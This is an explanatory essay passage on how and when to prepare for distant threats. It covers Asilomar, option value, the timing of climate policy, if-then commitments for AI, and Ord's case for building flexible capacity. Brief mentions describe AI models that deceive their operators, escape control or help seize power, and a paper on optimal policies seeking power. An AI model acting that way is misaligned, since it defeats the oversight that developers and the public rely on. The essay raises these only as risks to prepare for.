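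Historians of the bomb often give more credit to the warning that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says the warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace found that it led to an advisory committee on uranium, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

An earlier start could even have made things worse, because high leverage also magnifies the damage from a mistake. Physics World reports that Szilard was later glad he had not begun searching for the chain reaction while he lived in Britain, because his results might have helped Germany get the bomb first.

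One exceptional physicist foresaw the form of a weapon about a decade ahead, which is encouraging evidence that such predictions can be accurate. But Grace studied him because he was already famous for being right, so his case doesn't show how many equally confident scientists were wrong. His most useful work also came in 1939, six years before the bomb and after the key discovery, and Grace could find nothing that his 1934 patent changed.

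### Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The obvious next step was to put the combined DNA into the bacteria, but Berg dropped that experiment after another scientist, Robert Pollack, raised concerns. A year later new methods made it possible to combine DNA from any two organisms, and researchers worried that someone would create a new pathogen, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer.

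In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Baltimore (2022), a member, recalls that the committee produced its statement in a day of meetings. Everyone complied, including those who disagreed with the request. The pause lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health made these guidelines a condition of funding.

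*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that the dangers were almost nonexistent. That does not make the caution unreasonable, since its advocates did not necessarily think harm was likely, and scientists still disagree about whether they should have known better in 1975. General laboratory safety improved because researchers from other fields, who had often handled microbes carelessly, had to learn better habits. The field also avoided federal regulation apart from the funding condition, though this may not have benefited people outside the field.

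It is less clear whether the guidelines would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines that organisms escape from laboratories about once a month and that precautions halve the chance of this. The precautions would halve the problem if the organisms caused brief stomach aches, but would delay disaster by only about a month if a single escape would destroy civilisation. The scientists also relied partly on a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was supposed to be unable to survive in the wild, but it proved hardier than they thought.

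The participants at Asilomar, which people sometimes cite as a model for preparing for distant threats, were dealing with experiments they could already do. Baltimore told Grace that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. She also found no sign that anyone had foreseen the technology many years ahead, so nobody could have done targeted work on it decades earlier.

Asilomar is a better test of Collingridge's dilemma than of long-range planning, because the technology was only a few years old and few people depended on it yet. The scientists chose rules they could easily relax, and relaxed them as evidence of safety came in. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make a voluntary agreement harder now, which fits the idea of entrenchment. Yet companies at the time, which had no formal obligation to follow the guidelines,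 generally did so more strictly than universities.

Such episodes are rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* identifies only six that somewhat resemble AI development, including these two. Self-governance seems more likely when the risk is salient, the government might otherwise step in, the field is small, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it. A field is usually smallest at the beginning, but salient risks and government interest tend to come later. The best time to persuade a whole field to hold back may therefore be after the danger has become visible but before too many people depend on the technology.

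## When is it better to wait for more information?

Astronomers lost little by waiting two months for a better orbit of asteroid 2024 YR4. Economists have a method for working out when waiting like this is worthwhile.

Suppose a government hears of a threat that has a 15 per cent chance of being real. If it is real and nobody prevents it, it will do damage worth 100. The government can prevent it now for 10. If it waits, it will find out whether the threat is real and can then still prevent it, but at a cost of 40. (These are made-up numbers.)

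Waiting is the best choice here, even though late prevention costs four times as much as acting now. Acting now costs 10, while waiting costs only 0.15 × 40 = 6 on average, because there is an 85 per cent chance that the threat isn't real and the government never has to pay anything. Ignoring the threat costs 0.15 × 100 = 15 on average, so a simple cost-benefit analysis that compares only acting now with never acting would lead the government to act too early.

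Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Here it is 4, the difference between the better of the two final decisions the government could make today (10) and waiting (6).

### Forests and factories

The idea comes partly from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that uncertainty about environmental costs is often a reason to restrict an activity. Fisher later restated their model in its simplest form. A landowner decides whether to preserve or develop a piece of land now, and decides again later. Development is permanent, and she won't learn how valuable the preserved land is until the second decision. Developing now would make that knowledge too late to help her, whereas she can still develop later if she preserves the land.

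An analyst who replaces every uncertain benefit with its average misses this advantage and recommends development too often. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached the same conclusion without assuming any dislike of risk. His example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

In symbols, let P be the later benefit of preserving the land and D the later benefit of developing it. The value of learning before choosing is

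E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

where E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. This value can never be negative, because someone who learns the truth is free to ignore it and do what she would have done anyway.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A firm that builds a factory today cannot get its money back if the price of its product falls next year. It also gives up the chance to see next year's price before deciding, and Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the factory's cost. A factory that would otherwise only just pay for itself is therefore not worth building yet.

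Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concluded that the two theories are formally equivalent. Waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime, and what they learn is valuable only if they can still act on it. But the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites later work by Christian Traeger that treats the theories as related but distinct.

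In the example, learning the truth is worth 9 to a government that has already decided not to act yet, because it cuts the average cost from 15 to 6. But the option to wait is worth only 4 today, since the government could have acted for 10. Counting the full 9 as the benefit of waiting therefore overstates it.

Few researchers have measured option value in real environmental decisions. In a study of Costa Rican forests described in the OECD chapter, option value justified some extra conservation, but it mattered much less than correctly estimating the forests' ordinary values, such as their benefits to the rest of the world. Option value can also be large. Researchers asked 158 people how much they would pay to improve the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, and how much less they would pay if that meant giving up a year in which to learn more. The discount was more than 75 per cent of the total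 they would pay.

### Wasted money and permanent damage

Option value favours preserving the forest because developing it is irreversible. In the government's case, paying for prevention is irreversible too, so option value favours waiting. In many real decisions, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the example of a power company that has to install scrubbers to clean its smoke. The company cannot recover the money if the pollution turns out to matter little. But if nobody installs scrubbers and the pollution turns out to be serious, some of the damage to lakes and forests may be permanent.

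If the government in our example acts now, there is an 85 per cent chance that it wastes 10, an average loss of 8.5. If it waits, there is a 15 per cent chance that it has to pay 30 more than it would today, an average loss of 4.5. Waiting is better by 4, as we found above.

So far we have assumed that late prevention always works. If it instead fails half the time, a government that waits and finds the threat is real pays 40 for prevention and still has a 50% chance of suffering the full damage of 100, for an average cost of 40 + 50 = 90. Since the chance that the threat is real is 15%, waiting costs 0.15 × 90 = 13.5 on average, which is 3.5 more than acting now. The threat is no more likely than before, and the government still learns whether it is real, but it may no longer be able to prevent the damage by then.

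The general rule is to wait if

p × (L + f × D) < C.

Here p is the chance that the threat is real, L is the cost of late prevention, f is the chance that late prevention fails, D is the damage, and C is the cost of acting now. The rule assumes that early action always works and that late action is still worth trying.

If late prevention always works, the government should wait if the threat is less than 25 per cent likely. If late prevention fails half the time, that limit drops to 11 per cent. For a threat that is 15 per cent likely, waiting is better only if late prevention fails less than about 27 per cent of the time.

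If the threat's probability is below 10 per cent, option value doesn't change what the government should do today, because paying 10 to avoid an average loss of less than 10 is already not worthwhile. Option value changes the decision only between 10 and 25 per cent if late action is reliable, and only between 10 and 11 per cent if late action fails half the time. It therefore gives little reason to delay when late action is unreliable.

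These calculations use averages, but most people would pay extra to avoid a disaster. Acting now costs 10 for certain, while waiting for an unreliable remedy brings a 7.5 per cent chance of losing 140 (the damage plus the cost of the failed attempt). A cautious government might therefore act now at a somewhat lower probability than the rule suggests.

### Preparing without committing

The government can also choose something between full prevention and nothing. Suppose spending 2 now on preparation would cut the cost of late prevention to 20 and guarantee that late prevention works. The average total cost would then be 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 5.

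| Choice | Average cost if unprepared late action always works | Average cost if it fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 15 | 15 |
| Act now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 6 | 13.5 |
| Prepare, then wait | 5 | 5 |

Preparing is only slightly better than waiting if late action would have worked anyway, but much better if it might have failed. The decision to prepare also depends less on a precise forecast. If unprepared late action fails half the time, preparing is the best choice for any threat that is between about 3 and 40 per cent likely. A government can therefore decide to prepare without knowing whether the chance is one in twenty or one in eight.

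The example favors preparation because it leaves out the chance that the prepared response fails. If the response failed a third of the time, preparing would cost 10 on average, the same as acting now.

### If the truth comes too late

In all these cases, the government learns whether the threat is real while it can still respond. *Quasi-option value* warns that people gain nothing by waiting if it cannot resolve their ignorance. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds an exception for actions that may become more beneficial later. It also points out that delay often reduces the benefits gradually and sometimes means missing the chance to act altogether.

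Suppose the government's last chance to act arrives and it still knows only that the threat is 15 per cent likely. Prevention now costs 40, more than the average loss of 15 it would avert, so the government does nothing. It would have been better off paying 10 at the start.

If s is the chance of learning the truth in time, and late prevention always works, waiting costs

6s + 15(1 − s).

This is less than 10 only if s is more than about 56 per cent. So a government considering a delay needs to ask what it expects to learn, and by when.

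Preparation doesn't remove this problem. Even the reduced price of 20 is too high for a threat that is still only 15 per cent likely, so a prepared government that learns nothing won't act, and will have spent 2 for no benefit. In this example, preparing is better than acting now only if the chance of learning in time is above 58 per cent, and better than waiting without preparing only if it is above 67 per cent. This kind of preparation works best alongside research that makes an early warning more likely.

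### The dispute over emission cuts

In the 1990s researchers argued about whether to delay cuts in carbon dioxide emissions. In a 1996 article in *Nature*, Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds compared different routes to the same final concentration of carbon dioxide. Emissions could begin to fall soon, or they could stay near their expected path for some years and then fall faster. Later cuts looked cheaper because power stations last for decades, and replacing them when they wear out costs less than scrapping them early. Technology would also improve in the meantime. But steep cuts later would depend on research and investment beforehand, so Wigley and colleagues did not recommend doing nothing.

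Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade answered in the same journal a year later. In their model, nobody knew yet which concentration would be safe, and the economy could change direction only slowly. If the safe level turned out to be low, a society that had waited would have to make sudden, very expensive cuts. They advised early attention to the carbon emissions of new and replacement equipment.

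Both sides relied on the fact that power stations last a long time, which is a reason not to tear down an old coal plant but also not to build a new one. In the worked example's terms, slow change makes late action more expensive and more likely to fail.

Economists then tried to work out which irreversibility matters more. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, Kolstad (1996) described how the two conflict. A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less now, in case the damage is permanent, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless.

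Pindyck's 1998 model supports delay. He assumed that people keep learning about a pollutant's harm but that some uncertainty about the future always remains. In one version, a simple cost-benefit analysis would start the policy as soon as the expected benefits covered the cost. With uncertainty, the harm from each ton of pollution must first reach γ/(γ − 1) times the level that would justify the policy under the simple analysis, where γ falls as uncertainty rises. If the discount rate is 4 per cent a year and the harm fluctuates by about 20 per cent a year with no overall trend, γ equals 2, so society should wait until each ton does twice as much harm as that level.

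Another version shows both irreversibilities at work. The amount of pollution itself is unpredictable, and society should act once it passes a threshold:

| | Pollution never breaks down | 2 per cent breaks down each year |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate uncertainty | 6.7 million tons | 13.1 million tons |
| Four times as much uncertainty | 16.2 million tons | 25.8 million tons |

Greater uncertainty is a reason to wait, but the more permanent the pollution, the stronger the reason to act sooner. Uncertainty has the larger effect in this model because starting the policy commits society to all of its future costs, whereas waiting another month adds only a month of emissions. Pindyck conceded that it may be extreme to assume that none of these costs can be avoided later. A government has less reason to delay if it can cheaply abandon a policy that proves unnecessary.

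Fisher and Narain (2003) also found that sunk investment had a stronger effect than the persistence of greenhouse gases. This may be because society can offset some past emissions with deeper cuts later, so past emissions are a serious constraint only if even very deep cuts would not be enough. However, later cuts cannot undo the damage from a catastrophe. In the same model, the best initial investment was larger if higher greenhouse gas concentrations made damage more likely.

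Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that the prospect of scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only under restrictive, though plausible, conditions. People's "prudence", meaning how strongly an uncertain future makes them set more aside today, must be more than twice their aversion to risk.

In the most common family of economic models, if a person consumes c and has relative risk aversion γ (a different quantity from Pindyck's γ), her absolute risk aversion is γ/c and her prudence is (γ + 1)/c. Prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion only if γ is less than 1. Many economists assume γ is greater than 1, so in their models the prospect of better science is a reason to do less now. Unless we can determine people's actual attitudes to risk, the theory can support either doing more now or doing less.

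More than twenty years after the dispute began, Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, still thought that nobody knew which irreversibility was stronger. But he gave more weight to another reason for acting early. Cutting emissions works like insurance against a small chance of catastrophic warming, and that insurance could be worth a lot to people who dislike risk. The uncertainty that makes it valuable also kept him from saying exactly how much it is worth.

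Waiting has also taught people less than its supporters might have hoped. A central question in climate science is how much the world would eventually warm if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. Pindyck points out that uncertainty about the answer grew between the 2007 and 2014 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. The panel's likely range in 2014 was 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same as in its first report in 1990. It narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C only in 2021. A government that decided in 1996 to wait for a more precise estimate would have waited 25 years, while carbon dioxide continued to build up.

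Models can't settle the dispute without a realistic estimate of how fast people will learn. Slow progress on that central question weakens the case for waiting on climate change, but it doesn't justify every early expense. Replacing equipment with cleaner versions as it wears out is a good compromise because it avoids most of the waste that worried Wigley and colleagues and most of the lock-in that worried Ha-Duong and colleagues.

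### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice about advanced AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., January 2025) called it the "evidence dilemma". AI can advance quickly, so governments may have to weigh its risks before they have much scientific evidence. Precautions based on weak evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if governments wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent the harm.

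The more than 100 experts who contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still faced the same dilemma a year later. AI systems were rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks was slow to emerge. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* summarizes their position that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting without enough is also risky.

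One proposal is to make "if-then" commitments, which set out in advance which evidence will trigger which action. For example, a developer might commit to strengthen its security if a certain test shows that its model has dangerous skills, and to hold back the model until it has done so. Bengio and colleagues described frameworks of this kind in 2025, alongside others that require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. When the evidence is unclear, a developer can go ahead under an if-then commitment but has to stop if it must first prove safety.

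The worked example suggests how much evidence a trigger should require. A prepared government can pay 20 to prevent damage of 100, so it should act once the threat is more than 20 per cent likely. An unprepared government has to pay 40, so it should act once the threat is more than 40 per cent likely. If its response also fails half the time, paying 40 prevents damage of only 50 on average, and the threat has to be more than 80 per cent likely to justify acting. None of these thresholds requires certainty, and preparation makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

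A trigger also has to detect the threat, and even a fairly good one may not justify waiting. Suppose a warning sign appears 80 per cent of the time when the threat is real and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. An unprepared government that acts only on this sign will spend 40 about 20.5 per cent of the time, often on a false alarm. In another 3 per cent of cases, it will miss a real threat. Its average cost is 8.2 + 3 = 11.2, which is worse than acting at the start, even if late prevention always works. For a prepared government using the same sign, the average cost is 2 + 4.1 + 3 = 9.1, slightly less than the cost of acting at the start.

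Triggers are easier to set for asteroids than for AI because astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a notice when that chance passes 1 per cent for an object above a certain size. AI researchers have no comparable number. In a press release about the 2026 report, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, one commentator recommended capability thresholds and if-then commitments but warned that there were few quantitative benchmarks and large gaps in the evidence.

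Triggers also depend on foresight, because whoever writes one has to guess what form the danger will take. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons will not detect whether it deceives its operators. Developers also have a reason to test lightly, or to reinterpret the threshold, if a positive result would delay a profitable product. Outside testers can reduce that temptation, but they also need to run their tests early enough for someone to respond. When a safeguard takes two years to build, six months' warning is useful only if someone has already started building it.

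## Why might knowledge and capacity keep their value when forecasts fail?

People who start building a safeguard before a warning arrives may build the wrong one. In his 2014 essay, Ord therefore proposed focusing early effort mainly on work that will be useful whichever safeguard is needed. He identified three kinds of work that are more valuable the sooner people do them: course setting, self-improvement and growth.

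### Course setting, self-improvement and growth

Course setting means checking whether an effort is going in the right direction and redirecting it if it isn't. Ord suggested, for instance, that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible) might be training specialists in one existential risk when they needed people with more general skills. The earlier they noticed, the fewer people they would have trained for the wrong job. Suppose 100 people are working on a problem and a better plan would make each of them 10 per cent more useful. Adopting the plan twenty years before the threat arrives adds the equivalent of 200 years of one person's work, compared with 20 if they adopt it two years before.

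Course setting needs some foresight too, but a movement can decide whether to train specialists or generalists without knowing what is coming, because the choice depends mostly on how uncertain the future is. Ord considered his own essay an example of course setting.

Self-improvement covers any lasting increase in what a person or an organisation can do that needs little upkeep. Ord's examples include a university degree, better time management and political influence. An organisation can become more efficient or less likely to collapse. Suppose a year of training makes someone 10 per cent more productive. If she has thirty years left before the threat arrives, she gives up one year of work and gains the equivalent of 2.9 years' work. If she has five years left, she gains only 0.4, which is less than the year she gave up.

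Growth means using today's work to obtain more work or money later. Ord expected an investment to earn a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. Recruiting can bring much faster growth, because new members recruit others. He thought a movement could grow by more than 10 per cent a year at first, and that an extra hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred more hours of work later.

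Ord has since described how he decided to donate much of his income to help people in the poorest countries. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can to encourage others to donate much of theirs. Membership grew from the two founders to more than 10,000 people in seventeen years, an average of about 65 per cent a year. Ord credits the members with thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

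But this is a success story told by a founder, and someone starting a new movement can't count on the same result. If 49 out of 50 new movements achieved nothing and the fiftieth multiplied its founders' work a hundredfold, the work would only double on average, no better than leaving money invested for a few decades.

Growth also slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to persuade. Ord's example is an organisation that raises its yearly income from $10,000 to $1,000,000 and then stays there. He suggests treating such a change as self-improvement rather than growth. The distinction matters a good deal for his hundredfold estimate, because if a movement will reach its maximum size long before the threat arrives, an extra hour of recruiting today gets it there a little sooner but leaves it no larger when the threat comes.

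### Leaving the choice of target until later

Ord lists money, earning potential, political influence and supporters among the resources that resist nearsightedness. Building them up leaves the choice of target to people closer in time to the threat. In the invented example at the start, people ten years from the threat are six times as likely to aim well as people thirty years from it.

Unlike spreading one's bets, building capacity lets a planner choose after learning which threat is coming. Suppose there are ten equally likely threats and exactly one will come. If she puts all her effort into one threat, she has a one-in-ten chance of doing the whole job. If she divides her effort equally among all ten, she is certain to do a tenth of it. As long as each bit of work is as useful as the last, the two plans achieve the same on average, but the second is less risky. If she instead builds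 a fund and waits to see which threat is coming, she can spend all of it on the right one and achieve up to ten times as much as either plan does on average. She loses this advantage, called option value, if she learns too late or if the fund can't buy what she needs.

A reader of Ord's *Broad Timelines* made a similar point, citing *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The reader took from it that an agent whose future goal is random does best by keeping more choices open. Here too, an option helps a planner only if she can still use it once she knows her goal.

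Ord guessed that early specific research could lose more than nine-tenths of its value. He also thought it quite plausible that the same labour could produce ten times as much value if used for growth or course setting, though he did not say ten times as much as what. If both guesses use the same baseline, an early hour of growth would be worth more than a hundred early hours of specific research, but he never made that comparison.

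He concluded that the best career advice might change as a threat approaches. People would begin with movement building and course setting, then accumulate flexible resources, and take up specialist technical work last. Forethought reasons similarly about AI. If advanced AI takes longer to arrive, people have more time to build resources and understand the problem. Direct work on preventing an AI takeover has the most leverage if advanced AI arrives towards the early end of a two-to-ten-year range.

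### A test for choosing capacity

Whether capacity is the better choice depends on its conversion rate, which is the share of a general resource's value that remains when people use it against whichever threat arrives. A nurse who can do half as much in an epidemic as a trained epidemic specialist has a conversion rate of 0.5.

Assuming that a threat does come, capacity is a better use of early effort than targeted work if

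r × g × c > a.

Here r is the chance that the capacity is ready in time, g is the factor by which it grows, c is the conversion rate, and a is the accuracy of targeted work started now.

In a hypothetical case, capacity has an 80 per cent chance of being ready when it is needed, doubles by then, and keeps half its value when people redirect it. Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.8. If targeted work has a 20 per cent chance of being well aimed, capacity is four times as valuable. But if capacity does not grow and keeps only a tenth of its value, the product falls to 0.8 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.08. Targeted work is then two and a half times as valuable, even though it will probably be badly aimed.

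We can also turn the test round and ask how high the conversion rate has to be. If capacity has an 80 per cent chance of being ready, it beats targeted work when its conversion rate is above these levels:

| Growth | Accuracy 0.05 | Accuracy 0.2 | Accuracy 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 25% | 63% |
| Twofold | 3% | 13% | 31% |
| Tenfold | 0.6% | 2.5% | 6% |

If people can barely foresee a threat, building capacity is better than guessing what to target, even if that capacity converts poorly into work on the threat. If targeted work has an even chance of being well aimed, then to be the better choice, capacity that doesn't grow must keep almost two-thirds of its value when converted. If targeted work is more than 80 per cent likely to be well aimed, it is better than capacity that doesn't grow, however well that capacity converts.

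Tenfold growth makes the conversion rate matter much less. The argument about flexibility is therefore important mainly to people who doubt that growth will be that large, because they need resources that convert well.

The test leaves out the leverage that people lose while capacity builds up. In the example at the start, a month of targeted work was worth 0.5 thirty years before the threat and 1.2 ten years before. If a month of early effort goes into capacity that others use ten years before the threat, its value in the first case is 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.96. This is about twice the value of early targeted work, whereas the simple test gave four times. In the second case the value is about 0.1, so targeted work is still worth more.

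Growth can also conflict with readiness. A fund that earns 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double, but Ord's median date for transformative AI is about twelve years away. If AI came early, the fund could still spend what it had, but a half-trained engineer or a half-built agency might be much less useful.

Counting people can exaggerate growth too. The project in the earlier example contains six years of strictly sequential work. If a movement spent thirty years recruiting and began that research only five years before the threat, it would fail at any size. The test therefore has to measure growth in useful work done before the deadline.

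But capacity has uses that the test doesn't cover. If no threat arrives, targeted preparations are usually worthless, whereas people can still spend the money on something else and the engineers can do other jobs.

### When early targeted work is still worthwhile

Ord made exceptions for some early research on particular threats. Such research can show whether a risk is credible and give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers, who may then do far more work on it than the original group could. It can also help with fundraising and recruitment. Ord thought a movement would be extremely difficult to hold together if its subject stayed too abstract for a long time.

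In each of these cases, the research is worth doing early because it contributes to course setting, self-improvement or growth. Even if its findings are obsolete by the time the threat comes, the people who produced them may have learned how to do research and persuaded others to join them.

A planner can allow for this by giving targeted work credit for any capacity it creates. In the first case above, the capacity project was worth 0.8 and the targeted project 0.2. If the targeted project also creates half as much capacity as the capacity project, its total value is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If it creates more than three-quarters as much, it becomes the better choice. That seems possible for research training, since people learn to do research largely by working on specific problems. It is less likely for a stockpile of one drug, because few people learn anything from building it.

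### Which resources convert well?

Nobody seems to have measured conversion rates for the main kinds of capacity, but there are some obvious differences between them.

Money can pay for anything that is for sale, a vaccine trial as easily as a telescope, but it can't buy experienced people or organisations that do not exist. 80,000 Hours' *Even if we can’t lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, a piece of careers advice, stresses that expertise, career capital (the skills, contacts and reputation that make someone effective) and smoothly running organisations take decades to build. If everyone saves money and nobody trains, there will be little to spend it on when the threat comes.

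The value of one resource depends on the supply of others. Suppose a fund could pay a thousand epidemiologists but only fifty exist. Doubling the fund would achieve almost nothing, while doubling the number of epidemiologists might nearly double what the fund could do. A donor who wants to know how much her money will achieve has to find out what capacity other people are building.

People can switch to working on a different threat more easily if their skills are general. Someone who can run a large project, analyse data or draft a law can use those skills against many threats, while an expert on one reactor design may have to start again. Retraining takes time, so switching is also easier with a few years' notice than in an emergency. 80,000 Hours thinks it may be entirely reasonable for a 30-year-old to build up fairly flexible career capital for security problems that will be most severe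 in twenty or thirty years.

Specialist knowledge can still apply to more than one version of a threat. Around 2016 Allan Dafoe told Ord about "AI governance", a field Dafoe was trying to found, and Ord didn't know what he was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Much of what they know about regulating AI may remain useful whether the danger comes from accidents, misuse or a system that escapes control, but little of it would help against an engineered virus. So someone who is sure that AI is the greater danger but unsure how it will go wrong can build this expertise. If she is also unsure whether AI or a pandemic is the greater danger, she needs something more general.

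Using knowledge does not deplete it, so ten teams can apply the same finding to ten different threats. General principles and methods last longest, while facts about a particular system can become useless when the system changes. What engineers learned from crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos should help them with other asteroids, but safety research closely fitted to the leading AI systems of early 2017 soon lost much of its relevance.

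Institutions vary more than any other resource in how useful they remain when a different threat arrives, because what they can do depends on their legal powers and staff. A network that warns of asteroids has procedures and trusted contacts but can do almost nothing about a pandemic. A science agency with broad powers could work on either threat. COVID-19 later tested general preparedness for disease.

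Some institutions are useful in fewer futures than they seem to be. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends setting up institutions and policies now to prevent an extreme concentration of power. One of its ideas is to spread data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. This could help against many possible attempts to seize power with AI, without anyone having to predict who would make them. But the plan depends on advanced AI still needing large data centres and scarce chips, and on today's democracies remaining democratic.

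Ord advises people who take seriously the chance that a threat is far away to be less keen on plans that closely fit today's world. By 2035, he points out, different companies may lead in AI and China may have overtaken its rivals in chipmaking. This also weakens the case for political influence, an item on his 2014 list. Influence over one minister ends when she leaves office, though influence that comes from a good reputation may last.

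General-purpose technology is easier to use against a threat nobody forecast when it speeds up a step that most responses share. Forethought suggests building and testing AI tools for collective decision-making before an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI. Responding to any large threat requires people to share information and agree on a plan, so better tools for this should help with most threats. A faster way to design vaccines is less general, but it would still help against many diseases that nobody has identified yet.

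Money, general skills and research methods are probably the safest of these resources for someone who knows very little about the threat. Institutions with a narrow remit and single-purpose technology are close to targeted work, so planners should judge them by how likely they are to be aimed at the right problem.

### Bostrom's case for strategy and capacity

Nick Bostrom reached similar conclusions in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* by asking which projects are worth supporting when so much is uncertain. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's guide to the last chapter, explains that he looked for projects that are robustly positive, meaning that they do good in many possible futures and according to many moral views. He also wanted them to be elastic to effort, meaning that a little more work makes a large difference.

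The projects that would help in most futures aren't always the ones a few people can advance. Peace between the great powers would help in almost any future, but a few extra campaigners may hardly affect it. By contrast, a few people might easily get a minor technical standard adopted in a new industry, and then discover that it made things worse.

Bostrom thought that strategic analysis and capacity building did well on both criteria. Strategic analysis includes the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could substantially change people's views about what to do. Such an idea can even show that a seemingly helpful plan is harmful. For example, trying to deflect a poorly tracked asteroid could push it into Earth's path.

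For capacity, he wanted a group of able people who take the future seriously and can respond to new information, such as a network of well-informed, discerning donors. He also cared about how people in the field share information and whether they can change their minds when someone finds a new crucial consideration. Strategic analysis and capacity are more useful together, because a discovery achieves little if everyone has already committed their money and careers.

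Bostrom applied similar reasoning to research and suggested postponing questions whose answers are not urgent. But he thought some targeted work might be cost-effective now, including technical research on AI safety and promoting better practices among AI researchers.

The same guide quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars and said that evil AI was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. This is a strong objection to early technical research, but a weaker one to training people who could do the research once it became possible.

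One member of the reading group replied that people would easily notice overpopulation on Mars, whereas with AI, the moment when technical work became possible might not be obvious and might come too late. Within about a decade, safety researchers could test their ideas on the leading AI systems. Anyone who had learned the relevant skills in the meantime could start immediately.

### Is preferring robust projects a mistake?

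Another reader objected that Bostrom's first criterion sounds like ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, because it can favor a project that does some good in more of the possible futures over one that does more good on average.

A player wins a prize if she draws a red ball from one of two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the second. Many people choose the first urn, but a player with no reason to expect more of either colour in the second has a 50 per cent chance with both. If she would pay extra to draw from the first, she would be paying to avoid a feeling of uncertainty, not to improve her chance of winning.

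The stakes are higher for someone trying to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a targeted project has a 10 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise does nothing, while a robust project always does 8. The targeted project does 10 units of good on average, so a planner who wants to do the most good on average but chooses the robust project because it can't fail gives up 2 units.

Ord would agree with this criticism. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact among the mistakes Ord sees most often. People may feel foolish if AI arrives before they finish a long project, but this doesn't show that starting it was a bad decision.

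Robustness can still be useful to someone who cares only about averages, if she has reason to distrust her estimates. The reader who raised the objection suggested this reply, since people may overestimate the benefits of their projects and underestimate the harms, and these errors may be worst for projects that work only if many assumptions hold. The reader found this plausible but thought Bostrom had not made the case. People also tend to pick the project with the highest estimate, which is often the one they have overestimated most.

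There is a standard correction for this. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a project's value is

w × (first estimate) + (1 − w) × (value of a typical project),

where w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. The less reliable the estimate, the smaller w is, and the closer the corrected figure comes to the typical value.

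Suppose a typical project does 2 units of good. The targeted project's estimate of 10 rests on a chain of guesses, so w is 0.25 and the corrected value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. The robust project's estimate of 8 rests on better evidence, so w is 0.75 and the corrected value is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. After the correction, the robust project is expected to do more good, so a planner can prefer it without being averse to uncertainty.

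This correction gives different advice from a general preference for robust projects once better evidence arrives. If new research left the estimate for the targeted project at 10 but made it as reliable as the estimate for the robust project, the targeted project's corrected value would rise to 8. A planner who uses robustness only as a correction should then switch to the targeted project, even though it still has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. A planner who values robustness for its own sake might stay with the robust project.

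The correction also applies to capacity building, because Ord's suggestion that an hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work is a speculative estimate too, and one he had good reason to hope was true. The essay *Why I'm skeptical about unproven causes and you should be* rejects such reasoning more broadly. Its author regards rough cost-effectiveness calculations for speculative causes, including existential risk, as unreliable and prone to common biases. The author therefore went back to donating to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, but made an exception for donations that would help them learn more about impact. That exception leaves room for some of the work that Ord calls course setting.

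## Did general preparedness help when COVID-19 came?

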